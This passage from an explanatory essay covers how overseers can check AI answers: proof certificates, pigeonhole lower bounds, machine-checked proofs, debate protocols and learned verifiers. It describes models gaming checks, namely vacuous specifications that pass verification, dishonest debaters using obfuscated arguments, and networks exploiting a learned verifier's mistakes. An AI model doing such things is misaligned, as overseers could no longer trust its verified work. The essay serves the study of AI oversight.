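| The program stops on a given input | A record of the run | Finite, with no computable bound |
| The program stops on every input | A ranking function and a proof that it always falls | No computable bound, and some programs have no such proof |
| The program runs forever | Sometimes a cycle that it repeats | No general certificate |
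| The statement is valid | A proof | Finite, with no computable bound |
| The statement is not valid | Sometimes a finite counterexample | No general certificate |

Turing's theorem implies that not every program that runs forever has a checkable certificate showing that it does. If each one did, we could decide the halting problem by running a program while searching through all possible certificates, because either the program would stop or we would find a certificate. The same argument applies to statements that are not valid.

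Programs that stop on every input need a different argument. If each one had a certificate, a computer could list all the certified programs. Another program could then take a number n, run the nth program on the list with input n, and add one to the result. This new program would always stop, but its result on each input n would differ from the nth program's, so it would not be on the list and would have no certificate.

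### Why some refutations are so long

Resolution is a standard format for refutations and has a single rule. Given one clause that contains x and another that contains ¬x, it produces a new clause with all their other literals. In the four-clause formula from the beginning, (x ∨ y) and (¬x ∨ y) give y, and the other two clauses give ¬y. Combining y and ¬y gives the empty clause, which no assignment can satisfy. A computer can check each step quickly, but a refutation may have far too many steps to check.

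Armin Haken proved this in 1985 for formulas which state that n + 1 pigeons each have their own hole among n holes. The variable $p_{i,j}$ means that pigeon i sits in hole j, and the clauses are

$$p_{i,1}\lor\dots\lor p_{i,n}\quad\text{and}\quad \lnot p_{i,j}\lor\lnot p_{i',j}.$$

The first kind of clause gives every pigeon a hole, and the second stops two pigeons from sharing one. The formula for ten holes has only 110 variables and 561 clauses. But Haken showed that for n holes, every resolution refutation has length at least $2^{cn}$, for some constant c above zero. The survey *P ≠ NP, propositional proof complexity, and resolution lower bounds* notes that trivial refutations have length about $2^n$ times a polynomial, so no clever refutation is much better than the trivial one. Haken's result explains why the effort required by the solver Glucose grew so quickly on these formulas.

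A system that can define new variables avoids the problem. For the first n pigeons and the first n − 1 holes, let

$$q_{i,j}=p_{i,j}\lor(p_{i,n}\land p_{n+1,j}).$$

This removes the last pigeon and the last hole. If another pigeon was in the last hole, it moves to the hole the last pigeon left. The result is the same puzzle with n pigeons and n − 1 holes. Repeating the step leaves two pigeons and one hole, and the whole refutation has polynomial length. *Cirquent calculus deepened* (2007) credits Cook and Reckhow with short proofs that use such definitions, and Buss with short proofs in a system without them. Stronger systems do not always help, though. *The Proof Analysis Problem* (2025) cites exponential lower bounds for systems that limit how deeply formulas can nest "and" and "or".

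An overseer that accepted only resolution refutations could never reward a correct "unsatisfiable" on a pigeonhole formula with thousands of holes, because the refutation would be too long to write out. This holds even if the network had reached the answer by counting the pigeons and holes. A more flexible format would allow a short proof, but the network would still have to find it. If NP ≠ coNP, every format leaves some unsatisfiable formulas without short proofs.

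### Rewarding certificates instead of labels

A network trained on labels gives a false answer whenever its heuristic is wrong. If it must supply a certificate, the same mistake usually results only in a failed attempt. *Prediction* (Kleppmann, 2025) argues that when a language model writes proofs about software, it does not matter if it writes nonsense, because the proof checker rejects it and the model has to try again.

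If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, a network needs 1/p attempts on average, or 100 if p is 1%. A better heuristic raises p and saves computation, but it doesn't affect whether an accepted answer is right. Certificates also remove the advantage of the human simulator, since a sound checker doesn't accept a proof just because people would believe its conclusion.

When reward depends on a valid certificate, correct answers without one get no reward. When GPT-5 correctly judged that a program does not terminate, it supplied a valid witness less than half the time, so an overseer that required one would have discarded most of those verdicts. Training also stalls if certificates are too rare. If a network succeeds once in a million attempts, a batch of 1,000 attempts has about a 0.1% chance of containing any success.

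Failed attempts have to count as "unknown". If an overseer treats a long unsuccessful search as evidence that a formula is unsatisfiable, it is relying on a heuristic again, and the checker cannot catch its mistakes.

### Machine-checked proofs in 2026

Until recently, complete formal proofs of large programs took experts years. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. The libraries come from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that looks for bugs by fuzzing, or running code on many generated inputs to see whether it crashes.

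The project turned the expected outcomes of existing fuzz tests into theorems. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), each theorem states that a compiled test program exits normally on every input under 64 MB, with no crash, memory error or failed assertion. There are more than $2^{500{,}000{,}000}$ such inputs, so testing could cover only a tiny fraction of them. The work took a few weeks, and Claude patched bugs it found along the way.

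The proofs in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) average about 750,000 lines for each of the 239 test programs. No person could read all that, but nobody has to, because Rocq's kernel, the part of the proof assistant that checks each inference, accepted the proofs. Nobody needed labels identifying the safe libraries either. Anthropic is also publishing theorems that Claude could not prove.

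Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (September 2026) presented the first complete computer-checked proof that no positive whole numbers satisfy $a^n+b^n=c^n$ when n is a whole number greater than 2. Claude worked largely on its own for 11 days and wrote 13 million lines of Lean, including 29,500 intermediate theorems. Andrew Wiles's 1995 proof was 129 pages long and took months to verify.

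### What the checker does not check

A checker confirms that a proof establishes a formal statement, but people still have to decide whether it is the statement they wanted. For Fermat's Last Theorem this is fairly easy, since the statement fits on one line. The statements about software also depend on a model of a RISC-V processor, the Linux operating system and a fixed memory budget. They cover single-threaded test programs and do not exclude other bugs in the libraries.

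The danger is greater when a model writes both the statement and the proof. In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) give the example of a program that should return the largest number in a list. If the specification requires only that the result be at least zero, a program that always returns 0 passes verification with a valid proof, even though the correct answer for the list 5, 3, 7 is 7. A network rewarded whenever the verifier accepts its work could learn to write such weak specifications.

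Vempaty and colleagues rebuilt an existing system with Claude Opus 4.7. The system writes programs in Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier, and then translates them into Python. On one set of short programming tasks, the verifier accepted 99.1% of the programs, but 94.7% of the accepted programs had no "ensures" clause, which states what the result must satisfy. For these programs, the verifier had established other properties, such as termination, but not that the function returned the right result. They blame the use of acceptance as a measure, not the system, whose original prompt had no such clauses either.

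Their own system requires every program to refer to a separate specification, but 11.5% of its verified programs still failed hidden tests on one set of tasks and 14.8% on another. The obvious explanation is that the specifications missed part of the requirement, though faulty tests or translations would have the same effect.

A specification can also cover too little. In one task from *VERINA* (2025), a benchmark for verified code, a number k can be at most the number of distinct elements in a list. A model wrote a condition requiring k to be strictly smaller, so a proof about the resulting program would not have covered the case where the two are equal.

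Theorem generates specifications by a fixed rule instead of writing each one. In its *lf-lean*, models translated statements from Rocq into Lean, and the rule derived from the original code what they had to prove. The models translated 97% of 1,276 statements with proofs. People have to check only the rule, but the method works only for tasks where such a rule exists.

A formal proof may also differ from the written argument it is supposed to confirm. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, asked GPT-6 Astra to translate a faulty proof into Lean. The theorem was that $x^3-x^2-x+1$ is never negative when $x$ is at least −1. The faulty proof factored the expression as $(x-1)(x+1)^2$, while the correct factorization is $(x-1)^2(x+1)$. The model returned a valid Lean proof that used the correct factorization, so the successful check was no evidence of whether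 the written argument was valid.

Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches between the written and Lean versions of OpenAI's proof that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can blow up in finite time. For example, one estimate in the paper uses four extra derivatives, while the closest Lean version uses five. The researchers do not claim that the written proof is wrong. The Lean code establishes the theorem, but readers who want to rely on the paper's intermediate results still need to check them. They also argue that guaranteeing a faithful translation of arbitrary mathematical text is harder than the halting problem.

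Finally, every proof about software assumes that some other software works. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (kirancodes.me) describes an AI agent's attack on a verified compression program. In about 105 million test runs, the agent found no memory errors in the verified code. It did find a buffer overflow in Lean's runtime system, which the proofs assumed to be correct, and a way to crash the program's archive reader, which nobody had verified.

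### Questioning a stronger prover

A judge who can question a prover can check more claims than one who only reads a written proof. In 1990 Lund, Fortnow, Karloff and Nisan showed how a powerful prover can convince a polynomial-time judge that a formula is unsatisfiable, even if no short written proof exists. The judge picks its questions at random, so the prover cannot prepare for them.

The method turns the formula into a polynomial. For the three-clause formula from the beginning, let

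$$f(x,y)=\big(1-(1-x)(1-y)\big)\big(1-x(1-y)\big)\big(1-(1-x)y\big).$$

If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, f equals 1 for assignments that satisfy the formula and 0 for the others. The four values therefore add up to the number of solutions, which is 1. Suppose a dishonest prover claims that the total is 0.

The judge asks for the polynomial $g(x)=f(x,0)+f(x,1)$. The correct answer, $g(x)=2x-x^2$, would expose the lie because $g(0)+g(1)=1$. The prover must therefore send a different polynomial whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 0. Because there are three clauses, the polynomial can have degree at most 3, and two different polynomials of that degree agree at no more than three points. The judge picks a number at random from a large range, and the two polynomials almost certainly differ there. If the number is 5, for example, the correct value is $g(5)=-15$.

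The prover now has to defend a false claim about f(5, 0) + f(5, 1). The judge treats y the same way. No variables are left after that, so the judge computes the last value of f itself and catches the lie. To keep the numbers small, all the arithmetic uses remainders after division by a large prime. If the prime is above a million, a lying prover has at most a three in a million chance of escaping in each round.

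With n variables there are n rounds, which is little work for the judge, but the prover's work is a problem. The obvious way to find the first polynomial is to sum f over every assignment of the remaining variables, and with 75 variables there are $2^{74}$ such assignments. A network with realistic computing power could not do this, even if it had correctly recognized the formula as unsatisfiable.

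Adi Shamir soon extended the method to every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. PSPACE contains both NP and coNP.

### Debate

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training two AI systems against each other. They take turns making short statements about a question, and a person decides which gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum, so each system has an incentive to expose the other's mistakes.

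In theory, debate can also settle any problem in PSPACE. Suppose debater A claims that a calculation with a trillion steps gives a certain result. A states what the computer's memory contained at the halfway point, and debater B chooses the half that contains a mistake. They repeat this with the chosen half, and after about 40 rounds only one step remains for the judge to check.

Debate also lets a judge accept "unsatisfiable" without a refutation. Debater A claims that a formula has no solution, and debater B wins by showing one. The verdict is reliable only if B would find any solution that exists. If NeuroSAT played B, A could claim that a satisfiable formula has no solution and win whenever NeuroSAT failed to find one.

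The theoretical result therefore assumes extremely powerful debaters. In 2018, the only experiment used images of handwritten digits. Irving and colleagues wrote then that much more research was needed to find out whether debate works with human judges.

### Obfuscated arguments

By December 2020, a team including Barnes and Christiano had tested debate with human debaters and judges. *Debate update* reports that a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to find. The team had no solution to this "obfuscated arguments" problem.

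*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of an obfuscated argument using prime numbers. Let x be the product of two large secret primes. The Miller–Rabin test quickly shows that x is not prime, but it does not reveal the factors, and neither debater can find them. One debater, A, nevertheless claims that x is prime. As evidence, A divides the possible factors into ranges and claims that none contains a factor of x.

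B knows that at least one of these claims is false but not which one. With ten ranges up to the square root of x, exactly one contains a factor, so B has a 1 in 10 chance of picking it. A then divides the range B picked into ten smaller ones. After three rounds, the chance that B's range still contains the factor is one in a thousand, and if the factor has 150 digits, the debate may last about 150 rounds. At the end, the judge divides x by a single number, finds that it is not a factor and declares A the winner.

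The debate would look the same if x were prime, so the judge learns nothing from A's victory. In this example, the judge could let B run the Miller–Rabin test. But in other debates, B may know that a claim is false for reasons too long or too unfamiliar for the judge to follow.

### Writing out the whole argument

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) removed the need for an extremely powerful honest debater. In its protocols, the honest side needs only a polynomial number of steps, even if the dishonest side can use exponentially many.

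The protocols avoid obfuscation by making debaters write out a complete argument that people could judge step by step. The opponent can then check each step and point to a wrong one, and the judge looks only at that step. In the prime number example, A would have to write out every division, which is impossible for large numbers.

This also excludes honest claims that have no complete argument of manageable length. The later paper compares the requirement to documenting every part of a program thoroughly enough to answer any plausible criticism in advance. Even a polynomial number of steps can be far too many in practice.

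### Putting probabilities on the parts

Prover-estimator debate, the protocol in the 2025 paper, keeps the step-by-step questioning. The prover, Alice, still breaks a claim into smaller ones, but the second debater, an estimator called Bob, only has to give the probability that each is true rather than find the false one. Alice then says whether a probability is too high or too low and picks a claim to examine further. If she is right about the direction, her reward is proportional to the size of Bob's error.

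In the prime number example, Bob can say that exactly one of the ten ranges contains a factor and that each is equally likely, which is consistent with x not being prime. He therefore gives each claim of "no factor here" a probability of 90%. The range Alice picks probably contains no factor, so Bob is off by only 10 percentage points. After another round of obfuscation, he is off by about one point. Alice cannot earn much because she does not know where the factor is either.

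Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that for any strategy Alice uses, Bob has a strategy that keeps her average reward for wrong answers low. Bob's strategy takes more computation than Alice's, by a factor that grows as $2^{3q}$, where q is the number of smaller claims per round. Since $2^{3q}$ is 64 for two claims and about a billion for ten, q has to stay small.

An honest Alice can win under two conditions. She must be able to answer every smaller claim that may come up, and her argument must be stable. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each smaller answer is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion changes with probability at most

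$$\rho\cdot\varepsilon.$$

Suppose two thirds of studies find that a drug works, and we conclude that most studies find this. A quarter of the favorable studies would have to be wrong to overturn that conclusion. If a random quarter of them is always wrong, each favorable study has a 25% chance of being wrong but the conclusion fails every time, so ρ = 4 regardless of the number of studies.

A deduction is much less stable. If all q of its steps are needed, one wrong step at a random position ruins the conclusion, even though each step is wrong with probability only 1/q. So ρ is at least q. The protocol saves work over writing out the whole argument when ρ is much smaller than q, so it is better suited to conclusions that rest on many separate pieces of evidence than to long proofs.

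One theorem also states when training should lead Alice to answer correctly. For 95% accuracy with ρ = 4 and a depth of five, both conditions must hold on all but about one question in 400,000. An earlier version of the paper had an error in its main theorem, which three of its authors found and fixed by changing the definition of stability.

The protocol withholds the reward from arguments that neither side can examine, rather than locating hidden errors in them. Even correct arguments of this kind go unrewarded, because the protocol cannot distinguish them from false ones. It also applies only to questions whose "yes" and "no" answers both have proofs that can be checked in limited time with the help of human judgment. If NP ≠ coNP, this excludes unsatisfiability in general, so the row of the table with exponentially long refutations remains a problem.

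### Learned verifiers

Most claims in ordinary language have no formal checker, so researchers have also trained networks to check them. Kirchner and colleagues did this with grade-school mathematics in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024). A small network, the verifier, learned to predict whether a solution was correct. A larger one, the prover, earned rewards for writing solutions that the verifier judged correct. These solutions had to be correct in the prover's "helpful" role and incorrect in its "sneaky" role.

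Over repeated rounds, the verifier became harder to fool, the helpful solutions became more accurate, and people with little time became better at judging them. Training only for correct final answers produced higher scores than this method, but the solutions were harder to follow.

Experiments on debate have mostly used language models as both debaters and judges. Brown-Cohen and colleagues cite three such studies from 2023 and 2024 as showing some signs that debate makes judgments more accurate on standard questions.

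A learned verifier is itself a heuristic, which changes what happens when a network tries again. Suppose a verifier wrongly accepts 5% of incorrect solutions, and a network keeps trying on a problem that it cannot solve. If the verifier's mistakes are independent, the chance that it accepts at least one of 50 wrong solutions is

$$1-0.95^{50}\approx 92\%.$$

A sound proof checker never accepts a wrong proof, but a learned verifier can. Training a network to produce whatever the verifier accepts makes this problem worse, because the network learns to exploit the verifier's mistakes. Adding a sneaky prover, which is trained to write wrong solutions that the verifier accepts, exposes some of these mistakes, but only those the prover finds. Kirchner and colleagues also needed correct answers to train their verifier, though they hoped that later work would need few or none.

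Where a proof format exists, the verifier does not have to be learned. In 2024, Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues trained a transformer to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers and prove its answer to a fixed, hand-written verifier. For example, to prove that the greatest common divisor of 12 and 18 is 6, it is enough to show that 6 divides both and that 6 = 18 − 12, since any number that divides both must also divide their difference. The network may still fail to find a proof, but the verifier will never accept a wrong answer.
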